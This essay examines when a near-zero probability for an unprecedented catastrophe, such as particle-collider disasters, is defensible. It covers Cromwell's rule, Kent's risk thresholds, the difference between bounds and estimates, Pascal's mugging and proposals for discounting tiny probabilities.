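# When a near-zero probability for an unprecedented catastrophe is defensible

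## What a near-zero probability claims, and why zero is a special case

People who judge the risk of a disaster usually start with how often it has happened before. They have no past cases to count for an unprecedented catastrophe, meaning a disaster whose type or cause has never been recorded. In 2008, for example, two plaintiffs asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, answered that there was no danger.

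"No danger" can mean a probability of zero, or it can mean a near-zero probability, one that is far below everyday risks, at about one in a million or less, but still above zero. Later evidence could change the speaker's mind only if the probability they started with was above zero.

### Credence, odds and evidence

The probability that the collider will destroy the Earth is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It is not a frequency, because nobody can run the collider beside many Earths and count how many are destroyed. Some people object that one-off events have no probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* addresses this objection using questions such as whether people will land on Mars before 2050.

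The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, defined a credence through a choice between two gambles. One pays a prize if the statement is true, and the other pays the same prize if a random draw from an urn produces a white ball. Someone who doesn't care which gamble they get when the urn holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones has a credence of one in a million. The definition still fixes the size of the number when the statement is that the world will end, but it fits that case a little less well. Lindley held that a gamble means something only if someone can settle it, and people could settle this one only if the world didn't end.

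Odds are easier to work with than probabilities when the numbers are very small. The odds on a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1:1 and 90% is 9:1. A probability of one in a million is odds of 1:999,999, and for most purposes the two can be treated as equal. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so one in a thousand and one in a million are three orders of magnitude apart.

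Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence on new evidence, is a single multiplication in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) gives an example. Someone rolls a die out of sight. A bell rings with probability 20% if the die shows a 1, and with probability 10% if it shows anything else. The prior odds of a 1 are 1:5. If the bell rings, multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives posterior odds of 2:5, a probability of about 29%.

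### Event, cause and period

We can't assign a probability to "the collider is safe" until we specify the event, its cause, and a deadline. "A black hole made in the collider destroys the Earth before the machine closes" includes all three. Changing any of them should usually change the probability.

A disaster that kills at least a million people is at least as probable as one that kills everybody, because the first category includes the second. The probability of a disaster from one cause doesn't limit the total from all causes. Ten unrelated mechanisms at one in a million each add up to about one in 100,000. The period matters too. A risk of one in a million a year, if it stays constant, is about one in 10,000 over a century and about 1% over ten thousand years, so two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may just be using different periods.

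That last calculation treats each year as an independent draw, but with a catastrophe from an untested cause, the doubt is often about whether it can happen at all. Yudkowsky points out in *Infinite Certainty* (2008) that being 99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4 means being 99% confident that the sum always comes out right, not that it does so 99 times in 100. Similarly, a credence of one in a million that the collider would destroy the Earth may mean that the dangerous mechanism almost certainly doesn't exist, but that if it does, an early run would be fatal. The probability for a century would then be hardly larger than the probability for the first year. The credence need not mean that one run in a million would destroy the Earth. Anyone who states the period should also say whether they mean a risk that recurs each year or doubt about whether the mechanism exists.

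Lindley would also state the information behind the number. He wrote every probability as p(X | H), the probability of X given what the person knows, H. Two people with different information can reasonably give different figures, and when they disagree, the obvious first step is to pool what they know. Because a person's information changes over time, a figure from before an experiment doesn't contradict one from after it.

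### Cromwell's rule

In August 1650 Oliver Cromwell was camped with an English army outside Edinburgh. He wanted the Church of Scotland to withdraw its support for the return of Charles II, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* recounts. In *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland* (1650), he asked the church's leaders whether everything they said was infallibly agreeable to the Word of God, and begged them, "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken." He gave little sign of considering that he might be mistaken himself, and the same letter expresses his confidence that the Lord would soon make His pleasure plain to all.

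Lindley borrowed Cromwell's name 330 years later. Cromwell's rule, in its usual form, is to give probability 0 only to what is logically false and 1 only to what is logically true. The reason is that no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Let A be the hypothesis and E any evidence with a positive probability. "A and E" can't be more probable than A alone, so if A has probability zero, so does "A and E". The probability of A given E is the probability of "A and E" divided by the probability of E, so it is also zero, whatever E is. Lindley thought it unreasonably rigid to disregard all evidence in this way, and he proposed adding the rule to the axioms.

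In his best-known example, reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, he recommends leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the Moon is made of green cheese. If the probability were zero, even "an army of astronauts returning with samples of the said cheese" would not change it. The rule does not apply to matters of logic, such as whether the millionth digit of π is a 7. Most people would give that a probability of one in ten before doing the calculation, but afterwards they can justifiably say 0 or 1.

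Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, compares a musician who claims to be able to identify composers with a drunk who claims to be able to predict coin tosses. Each gets ten out of ten. Suppose that both tests offer two equally likely answers each time and that real ability never fails. Luck then produces ten successes with probability 1 in 1,024, so the likelihood ratio is about a thousand for both. An observer who gave the musician even odds should now be about 99.9% sure. One who gave the drunk a chance of one in a million should now give him about one in a thousand, which is still sceptical, but another ten correct calls would bring that to about even odds. An observer who gave the drunk a probability of zero would stay at zero however many tosses he called correctly.

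People rarely assign a probability of zero on purpose, but a model can contain one unnoticed, as in Lindley's more worrying example. A scientist is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like the tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still puts the chance of a one next time at one half. This reasoning obeys the laws of probability, but because the scientist gave zero probability to the coin's being biased, no run of results could count as evidence of bias. Allowing for bias fixes this case, but the revised model would still fail on a sequence that strictly alternates, because it doesn't allow for patterns. Lindley advised using a simple model while it works, giving it a probability near one, and being ready to drop it.

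The scientist's own probabilities also give no warning of a mistake. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid, which shows that anyone who follows the laws of probability, including the believer in the fair coin, will be certain, by their own probabilities, of being well calibrated in the long run. Being well calibrated means that a person's stated probabilities agree with how often such statements come true.

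### When a positive number behaves like zero

Writing a very small number instead of zero seems an easy way to satisfy the rule, but how much it helps depends on how small the number is. Suppose evidence arrives with a likelihood ratio of ten million, far stronger than most evidence in any dispute about risk.

| Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
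| one in a million | about 1 to 1,000,000 | about 10 to 1 | about 91% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 1 to 10²⁰ | about 1 to 10¹³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The person who started at one in a million now thinks the hypothesis is probably true. The person who started at 10⁻²⁰ has raised their probability by seven orders of magnitude, but only to one in ten trillion, which is still too small to change any decision. Following Cromwell's rule made no practical difference for them. To reach 91%, they would need three independent bodies of evidence of that strength in total. In the case of Cook's drunk, they would have to watch 67 correct calls in a row before the probability passed 50%.

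Real evidence is rarely that strong. If laboratories wrongly issue a certain kind of alarming report one time in ten thousand, a single such report has a likelihood ratio of at most ten thousand, however dramatic its contents. Someone who starts with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ will conclude that the instrument is broken, and will conclude the same from the next two reports.

The problem is worse for catastrophes. Lindley's astronauts could bring back samples of the cheese, but for a disaster that would kill everyone, the decisive observation is the disaster itself. Any evidence that persuades people in time has to be weaker, such as an anomaly or a flaw in a calculation. For the purpose of taking precautions, holding a credence that only overwhelming evidence could shift is the same as refusing to look. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ may sometimes be right, but anyone who states it is claiming to know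 in advance that no warning they could realistically receive would deserve to be taken seriously.

### Certainty on a logarithmic scale

In his case against certainty, Yudkowsky uses a scale that shows how far apart probabilities are. He takes the base-10 logarithm of the odds and multiplies by ten, which gives a value in decibels. Even odds are at 0, and each order of magnitude in the odds is 10 decibels. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio becomes addition. For example, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 20, which brings it to −20, or a probability of about 0.01. In these units, the table above shows one in a million rising from −60 to +10 and 10⁻²⁰ rising from −200 to −130.

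On the ordinary probability scale, the step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 looks much smaller than the step from 0.502 to 0.503, but in decibels the first is a move from 40 to 50 and the second a move from 0.03 to 0.05. One in a million and one in a billion also look close together, although it takes a thousandfold likelihood ratio to get from one to the other. Zero is at minus infinity on the decibel scale, so someone who starts at a finite point and adds finite amounts of evidence never arrives there, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* also notes. Evidence of limited strength therefore can't take anyone to a probability of zero for a catastrophe. Anyone who assigns zero must have started with it or treated some observation or argument as infallible.

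Yudkowsky goes further than Lindley and concludes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities at all, even for statements of arithmetic. He acknowledges that mathematicians would then have to rederive the theorems that rely on the probabilities of all the possibilities adding up to 1. His proposal looks unnecessary here. A change of scale can't settle whether a value is legitimate, since zero is an ordinary endpoint on the probability scale and infinitely far away on the log-odds scale. The case against assigning zero rests on the point about finite evidence, which holds whether or not 0 and 1 count as probabilities.

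*Infinite Certainty* adds a test for probabilities that are close to zero but not zero. Yudkowsky argues that being 99.9999% confident implies that one could make a million equally fraught statements and be wrong about once. Giving a catastrophe one chance in a million therefore implies that one could make a million denials of similar difficulty with about one mistake. The test is useful, but it doesn't rule out all small probabilities. Someone who says that a given ticket will lose a lottery with ten million tickets is entitled to put the chance of being wrong at one in ten million, because they could say the same about each of the other tickets. The test is a problem for claims that have no such set of comparable statements. Someone who gives a new kind of disaster one chance in a million has to say what the million comparable statements are.

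### Possible events with probability zero

Lindley confined his requirement to quantities with a finite number of possible values. Many philosophers have defended a stronger principle, regularity. Hájek's schematic version in *Staying Regular?* is that if something is possible, its probability is positive. Philosophers still dispute whether this can be right in general, and people who defend a zero probability for some catastrophe might hope the dispute supports them.

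*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) sets out the arguments that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms gave for regularity in 1980. Lewis objected that a person who has zero credence in something and learns by Bayes' theorem will stubbornly refuse to believe it, whatever the evidence. Skyrms argued that someone with zero credence in an event should think it fair to sell, for nothing, a ticket that pays the buyer a dollar if the event happens, even though the seller can lose money on this deal and can't make any.

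The difficulty arises when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a dart with a perfectly sharp point is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The probability that it lands exactly on the vertical line down the middle is below 1/100, because the line lies inside a strip one-hundredth of the board's width. The line also lies inside a strip one-millionth as wide, and inside ever narrower ones, so the probability is smaller than every positive real number. Yet the dart could land on the line. A fair coin that comes up heads on every one of infinitely many tosses is a similar case. Lewis and Skyrms responded by letting credences take infinitesimal values, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The "hyperreal" numbers that the mathematician Abraham Robinson introduced in the 1960s include such values.

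Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argued that even this fails. If p is the probability of heads on every toss, it equals the probability of heads on the first toss, one half, times the probability of heads on all the later tosses. But the later tosses are also an infinite sequence of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should also be p. Then p equals half of p, so p must be zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*, rejects the step that gives the two sequences the same probability, arguing that the two events do not match in structure as Williamson supposed. Pruss (2013), in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality*, proves that if the domain of possibilities is large enough, no assignment can give all of them positive values, hyperreal or otherwise. Hájek (2012), in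 *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, rebuts the defences of regularity one by one and rejects it as a requirement of rationality.

Easwaran's reply to the stubbornness argument matters most for practical cases. The proof that a credence of zero can never rise assumes that the evidence has a positive probability. If a person could learn something that itself had probability zero, such as the dart's exact position, the usual formula would divide by zero, and other accounts of conditional probability allow the credence to rise. If nobody can ever learn such things, there is no evidence the person is stubbornly ignoring. Either way, he concludes, the argument doesn't establish regularity. He adds that infinitesimals share the problem they were meant to solve, because a hypothesis with an infinitesimal credence can become credible only through evidence whose own probability was below every positive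 real number. The person at 10⁻²⁰ faces a less extreme version of the same problem, so a credence isn't responsive to evidence just because it is above zero.

Even if these objections show that regularity is false as a universal law, they don't justify giving a catastrophe next year a probability of zero. The critics' counterexamples need an infinitely precise dart, an endless run of tosses, or a vast domain of possibilities. "A black hole from the collider destroys the Earth before the machine closes" can only be true or false, so it is one of the finite cases Lindley had in mind. The evidence that bears on it, such as a measurement or a corrected calculation, has an ordinary positive probability, so Easwaran's way out isn't available. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that infinite tosses and continuous spinners don't come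 up in scientific practice. Some other troublesome cases do come up, and he argues that scientists can handle them by choosing a probability measure that is regular enough for the purpose.

### What the rule does not settle

Cromwell's rule rules out a probability of zero for a catastrophe, but it sets no minimum above zero. Credences of 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹² both satisfy it, though they differ by nine orders of magnitude and may call for quite different decisions once multiplied by the stakes. Lindley's one in a million for the moon being made of green cheese was an illustration, not a recommended minimum. The possibility of being mistaken is a reason to allow for the chance that one's argument is unsound, but one has to estimate the size of that chance separately.

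Lindley expected that two people who obey all the rules and have shared all their information might still disagree. His remedy was to find an observation whose likelihood ratio both accept and use it to bring their views together. Enough evidence will do this, but limited evidence can leave them far apart. Suppose they assign the catastrophe probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹², and the available evidence favors it by a likelihood ratio of a thousand. The first person now thinks the catastrophe about as likely as not, while the second puts it at one in a billion.

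## How small the probability must be, given the stakes

Whether a credence of one in a million is small enough depends on what would be lost. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire needs no further thought, but the same chance of a billion deaths does. The usual way to account for the size of the loss is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected deaths. The second risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, although the most likely number of deaths is still zero.

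Choosing a limit on expected deaths is the difficult part, but once it is chosen, dividing it by the number of people the disaster would kill gives the highest acceptable probability. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and a limit of one allows about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Kent's thresholds

The physicist Adrian Kent took up this question in 2000, when some people feared a disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York. The fear was that the machine might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it met until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, gave theoretical reasons for thinking this couldn't happen. They also used astronomical evidence, such as the survival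 of the Moon, to calculate risk bounds, which are figures that the probability should not exceed. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, set the theoretical reasons aside and asked whether the bounds would be reassuring by themselves. With a world population of six billion, they look like this:

| Source of the bound | Bound for ten years of running | Expected deaths at the bound |
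|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The weakest bound in the first version of Busza and colleagues' paper was about one in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths. They wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million times the planned ten years. If every ten years carried the full risk their bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

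Kent's first threshold is for calling a risk negligible. He assumes that an experiment certain to kill one person would not be negligibly dangerous. He also assumes that a chance of many deaths is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain. The second assumption follows from two common principles of risk analysis, that people should be averse to risk and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Together, the two assumptions mean that a negligible risk must have expected deaths well below one. For six billion people, that requires a probability well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the first bound in the table is below that figure, and Kent doubts that it is far enough below, since it is equivalent to about a one-in-eight chance of killing somebody.

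The words "well below" matter because a risk just under the line may still be unacceptable. In his blog post *My adventures in demonology*, Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, considers a similar line of one in 10 billion, which keeps expected deaths below one. He observes that nobody would accept that standard for a chemistry experiment, since it would allow a chemist to face a 90% chance of being blown up.

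A risk can be acceptable without being negligible. Kent's test is whether the authorities would have let the collider run if they had known it would kill exactly the expected number of people. He guesses that most people would set the limit at around ten deaths or lower, and thinks the authorities would clearly have refused at 120.

The second threshold comes from existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. Such events would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as a representative number, which makes the standard about 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing this by six billion people gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a disaster that kills everyone. This is more than ten thousand times stricter than the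 first threshold when the first is spread over ten years.

This step assumes that society should treat all risks as strictly as it treats radioactive waste. It also makes the more doubtful assumption that the standard limits total deaths. The Board's figures applied to the individuals most at risk. If the purpose was to limit each person's risk to one in a million a year, a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everybody would meet the standard, because each person would face a one-in-a-million risk. Regulators who set a standard for a few hundred people living near a waste site probably didn't have to decide whether they were limiting total deaths or individual risk.

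The third threshold includes people who have not been born. Kent supposes that ten billion people at a time, each living a century, could inhabit the Earth for the billion years it has left. That is 10¹⁷ lives, or ten million times the number alive at once, so the acceptable probability falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻²² a year. He has to assume that future lives count as much as present ones, that preventing a life from starting is the same kind of loss as ending one, and that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting that long. The threshold isn't very sensitive to the last assumption. If the chance of surviving the full billion years were one in a thousand, and only that outcome counted, the threshold would still be around 10⁻¹⁹.

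The second assumption is more open to dispute. Kent supports it by citing the Board's statement that people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now. But protecting future people from radiation is different from ensuring that they exist. Kent admits that it is hard to say who is harmed if they never exist. He suggests that readers ask themselves whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who answer no do not need the probability to be below 10⁻¹⁵.

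### Bounds and estimates

These figures are upper bounds on the probability of the disaster, not estimates of it. An estimate is a judgement of the probability itself, like the three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly mentioned in connection with the first atomic bombs. A bound means only that if the probability were higher, we should probably have seen something that we haven't. The true value could be anywhere below the bound, and Kent notes that if current physical theory is right, the strangelet risk is exactly zero.

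It is therefore wrong to report a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ as a finding that the collider has one chance in 50 million of destroying the Earth. The multiplication can still be fair, because someone who offers a bound as the whole case for safety is asking others to accept any probability the bound allows. Kent's rule is to suppose the true probability equals the bound and ask whether one would still go ahead. If not, the bound isn't enough on its own, though it may still help alongside other arguments.

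In a note he added in 2015, Kent explains why the true risk could be as high as the bound. Busza and colleagues' figures correspond to a level of risk at which the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving until now. Its survival therefore gives little reason to think the risk is lower.

Physicists learned to avoid giving a probability of catastrophe. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a talk at CERN about the Large Hadron Collider, after which an audience member congratulated the speaker, John Ellis, on never having said "probability". Ellis agreed that this was deliberate and recalled approaching the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million. Rees gave him a statement that he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. CERN's chief scientist told *The New Yorker*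 that CERN officials had instructions to say the probability was zero. Johnson accepts that the public may mistake a bound for an estimate, but he thinks it reasonable to use the bound in place of an estimate when deciding whether to allow an experiment. Withholding the bound avoids that mistake, but then nobody can check whether it is small enough.

### Objections to the multiplication

Álvaro de Rújula, who worked with Dar and led CERN's panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, which gives about 120 expected deaths. Most people would have some sympathy with him. A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is comparable to a typical American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, and the collider would almost certainly kill nobody, which is different from causing 120 certain deaths.

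Kent answers that everyone already takes the size of a loss into account in other decisions. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a dollar is better than the same chance of losing a million dollars, and people pay more for insurance than their average loss in order to avoid rare large losses. By these standards, a small chance of killing everyone should count for more than the expected number of deaths alone. De Rújula could still reject the principle, but he would then need to give another rule for comparing small chances of large losses, rather than just say "absurd".

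Some of Kent's critics complained that he counted the costs of the collider and left out its benefits. He partly agrees. The 10⁻¹⁵ threshold might be too strict if the research had even a small chance of leading to a discovery that saved a great many lives, although a discovery could also cost lives. The comparison with 120 deaths still holds, because people who say they would not allow an experiment that killed 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. Benefits can also justify taking a risk without making it negligible, and the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible.

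Kent thought it too early to conclude, as others had, that such strict limits would stop all progress. Regulators already worked with limits of one in a million, and he believed that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have greatly lowered the bounds for the collider. He accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. Society would have to reconsider the policy if nobody could apply it consistently, but he wanted to see actual examples first. His answer is more convincing for the first threshold than for the third, because extra work might well lower a bound by two or three orders of magnitude, but it is hard to see what work could establish a bound of 10⁻²².

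The most influential objection inside the laboratories seems to have been that nature imposes larger risks anyway. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ a year, and perhaps one such impact in ten would cause human extinction. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is therefore acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar's main bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so it narrowly fails the test.

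Kent finds the test unconvincing, though he says that many thoughtful people accept it. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die naturally. The asteroid risk is also partly avoidable, since people can look for asteroids and try to deflect them. His reply looks right, if incomplete. People have had to live with natural risks, but that doesn't mean they would agree to add to them. A risk that passed the test at 10⁻⁹ a year would still mean up to six expected deaths annually.

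Kent wanted institutions to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the outcome. Setting the threshold first would at least prevent people from choosing one that the available bound happens to meet.

### Pascal's mugging

The opposite worry is that multiplying by the stakes gives small probabilities too much influence. Kent's third threshold already tends to do this, even though he assumed that humanity would stay on Earth. If humanity might settle other planets, the number of future lives grows and the acceptable probability shrinks, and both can continue for as long as someone imagines a larger future.

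*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave the problem its name. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even the far smaller 3↑↑↑3 is three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on, for more than seven trillion levels. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but the chance that it is true would have to be unimaginably small to offset a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3. The standard formal ways of favouring simple hypotheses don't guarantee that a threat becomes less probable in proportion to the number of victims, because they penalise a hypothesis for the length of its description, and a few extra symbols can describe a vastly larger number. Yudkowsky had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

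Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal can refuse at first because larger promises are harder to keep. He gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times the money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that make a large promise as easy to keep as a small one. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected happy days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

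Not every small probability with large stakes raises this problem. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. The British waste standard is an example, and it is meant to prevent only a few deaths. The suspicious cases are those like a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives, where the argument rests almost entirely on the size of the stakes.

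### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

An obvious remedy is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to resolve his own puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected winnings (a half times two dollars, a quarter times four, and so on), so the expected winnings are infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. The puzzle goes away if the player ignores the very long runs of tails.

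Later writers suggested figures. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man doesn't worry about it. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed one in a million for an individual's decisions and 10⁻¹⁵ for matters affecting all of humanity, dividing by a billion to allow for the number of people. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argued that people should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes, because those who don't will sometimes accept a high probability of ruin for a remote chance at a prize. Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) made the weaker claim that a rational person need not consider outcomes below some positive probability.

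A cut-off is compatible with Cromwell's rule, because someone can keep a positive credence, which evidence may later raise, and treat it as zero only when making a decision. But the choice of cut-off alone decides the collider case. Every bound in the table above is below Buffon's cut-off and would be treated as zero, but none is below Borel's figure for humanity, which equals Kent's second threshold. Borel in effect set his cut-off by the stakes, which Monton's rule forbids.

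Whether a cut-off excludes a risk also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game, obviously worth playing, that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. If N is large enough, every result has a probability below the cut-off, so someone who ignored them all would see no reason to play. The same problem arises with disasters. A risk of one in 100,000 over ten years is above a cut-off of one in a million, but the risk on any one day is less than three in a billion, so a person who considered each day separately would ignore all of them. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this is unavoidable, and that people who use cut-offs will act differently depending on how they divide the possibilities.

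Barrington adds that a cut-off means that all risks below it count the same. With a cut-off of one in a million, the operators of a collider would have no reason to spend anything to reduce the risk from one in 10 million to one in a trillion, even though this would reduce expected deaths in a population of six billion from 600 to nearly zero.

Petra Kosonen, who has studied these proposals in most detail, notes in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that discounting small probabilities for each individual may give different results from discounting them for the whole population. Suppose a product gives each of six billion people an independent one-in-10-million chance of death. Each person could ignore the risk, yet about 600 would die.

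Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines several more careful versions of the rule for discounting small probabilities and finds that they still face a serious problem. Most people would rather save ten people than one, and it seems that they should also prefer a one-in-10-million chance of saving ten to the same chance of saving one. Someone with a cut-off of one in a million may treat both chances as worthless. That would violate a principle that decision theorists call Independence, and people who violate it can be open to a "money pump", a series of choices that leaves them certain to lose.

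Giving up cut-offs has a price of its own. In Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Every exchange looks like a bargain. After 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an immensely long life, and dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must do one of three things:

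- refuse some exchange of this sort, however much larger the new prize is;
- accept an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize in place of a certain good;
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas call the first kind of theory timid and the second reckless. A cut-off is a form of timidity. If it is set at one in a million, the ticket holder must stop after about 13,800 exchanges and treat the next ticket as worthless, even though it is good for ten times as long and almost exactly as likely to work. They think timidity is, if anything, even less plausible for losses. The same cut-off means counting a disaster that kills a thousand people if its probability is just above one in a million, while ignoring one that kills everybody if its probability is just below.

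Some ways of limiting the influence of tiny probabilities don't use a fixed threshold. Martin Smith decides which possibilities to ignore by how abnormal they are rather than how improbable. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, requires people to choose one option over another only if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. When people are already very unsure how good the world will be, this weaker rule agrees with expected value in most ordinary cases. It stops requiring them to follow expected value when an option's advantage depends on sufficiently small chances of extreme results. How small those chances must be depends on the amount of background uncertainty, so the rule doesn't provide a single threshold for judging a collider.

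### Dropped pencils

Some cases like Pascal's mugging may need no cut-off, because the tiny risks cancel out. Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that their way of treating small risks would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. The expected losses are therefore equal, and the risk gives no reason to avoid dropping the pencil.

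In a comment on Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a reader put numbers on the complaint. The reader's example is a theory that all matter will turn into pencil if someone drops a pencil fast enough. If the physicists who reject this theory have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the theory has a 1 in 10 chance of being true if they are, its probability is 10⁻⁵. The reader says this means millions of expected deaths, but for six billion people the figure is 60,000, the same as for the weakest collider bound.

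The one-in-ten figure is the weak point. If physicists have made a mistake somewhere, that alone is no reason to believe this theory over countless others, including one in which a pencil left on a desk destroys the world. The strangelet hypothesis, by contrast, described a particular process that the collider might start and that would not start if the machine stayed off, and both groups of physicists thought the process worth analysing.

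Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider sometimes blurred this difference. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the machine would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man. Quantum mechanics gives almost anything some chance of happening, but the critics had asked about black holes, which the collider could produce according to some published theories.

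The argument that opposite possibilities cancel works less well against the mugger. In the comments under *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader argues that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another replies that the mugger said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance. That small difference wouldn't matter with ordinary stakes, but with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal to cancel, and there is no reason to think they are.

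### Kent's conditions for taking a small probability seriously

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, repeats his earlier point that a risk's seriousness depends on its impact as well as its probability. He recalls how much his colleagues resisted this, and thinks CERN's original arguments would be less readily accepted today. But he also accepts that Pascal's mugging is a real problem. He says that before letting a large product of probability and impact sway them, people should be confident of a lower bound for the probability and an upper bound for the impact, and should have looked for other hypotheses whose product is as large or larger.

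The mugger's story fails all three conditions. Nobody can establish a minimum probability for it, the mugger can raise the stakes whenever he likes, and anyone can invent a rival story with equally high stakes.

Kent applies the conditions to his own speculation that physicists will find a theory beneath quantum theory and that it will make far more powerful computers possible. He assigns 10% credence to the kind of measurement this might depend on, 4% to its allowing much more powerful computing in principle, and 1% to its doing so in the medium term. Even if his credences were a thousand times too high, he says, the product of probability and impact would be large enough to justify research, provided the mugging problem doesn't require a drastic reduction in the impact. He doesn't claim to have settled whether the idea ranks high enough beside the known risks to deserve attention.

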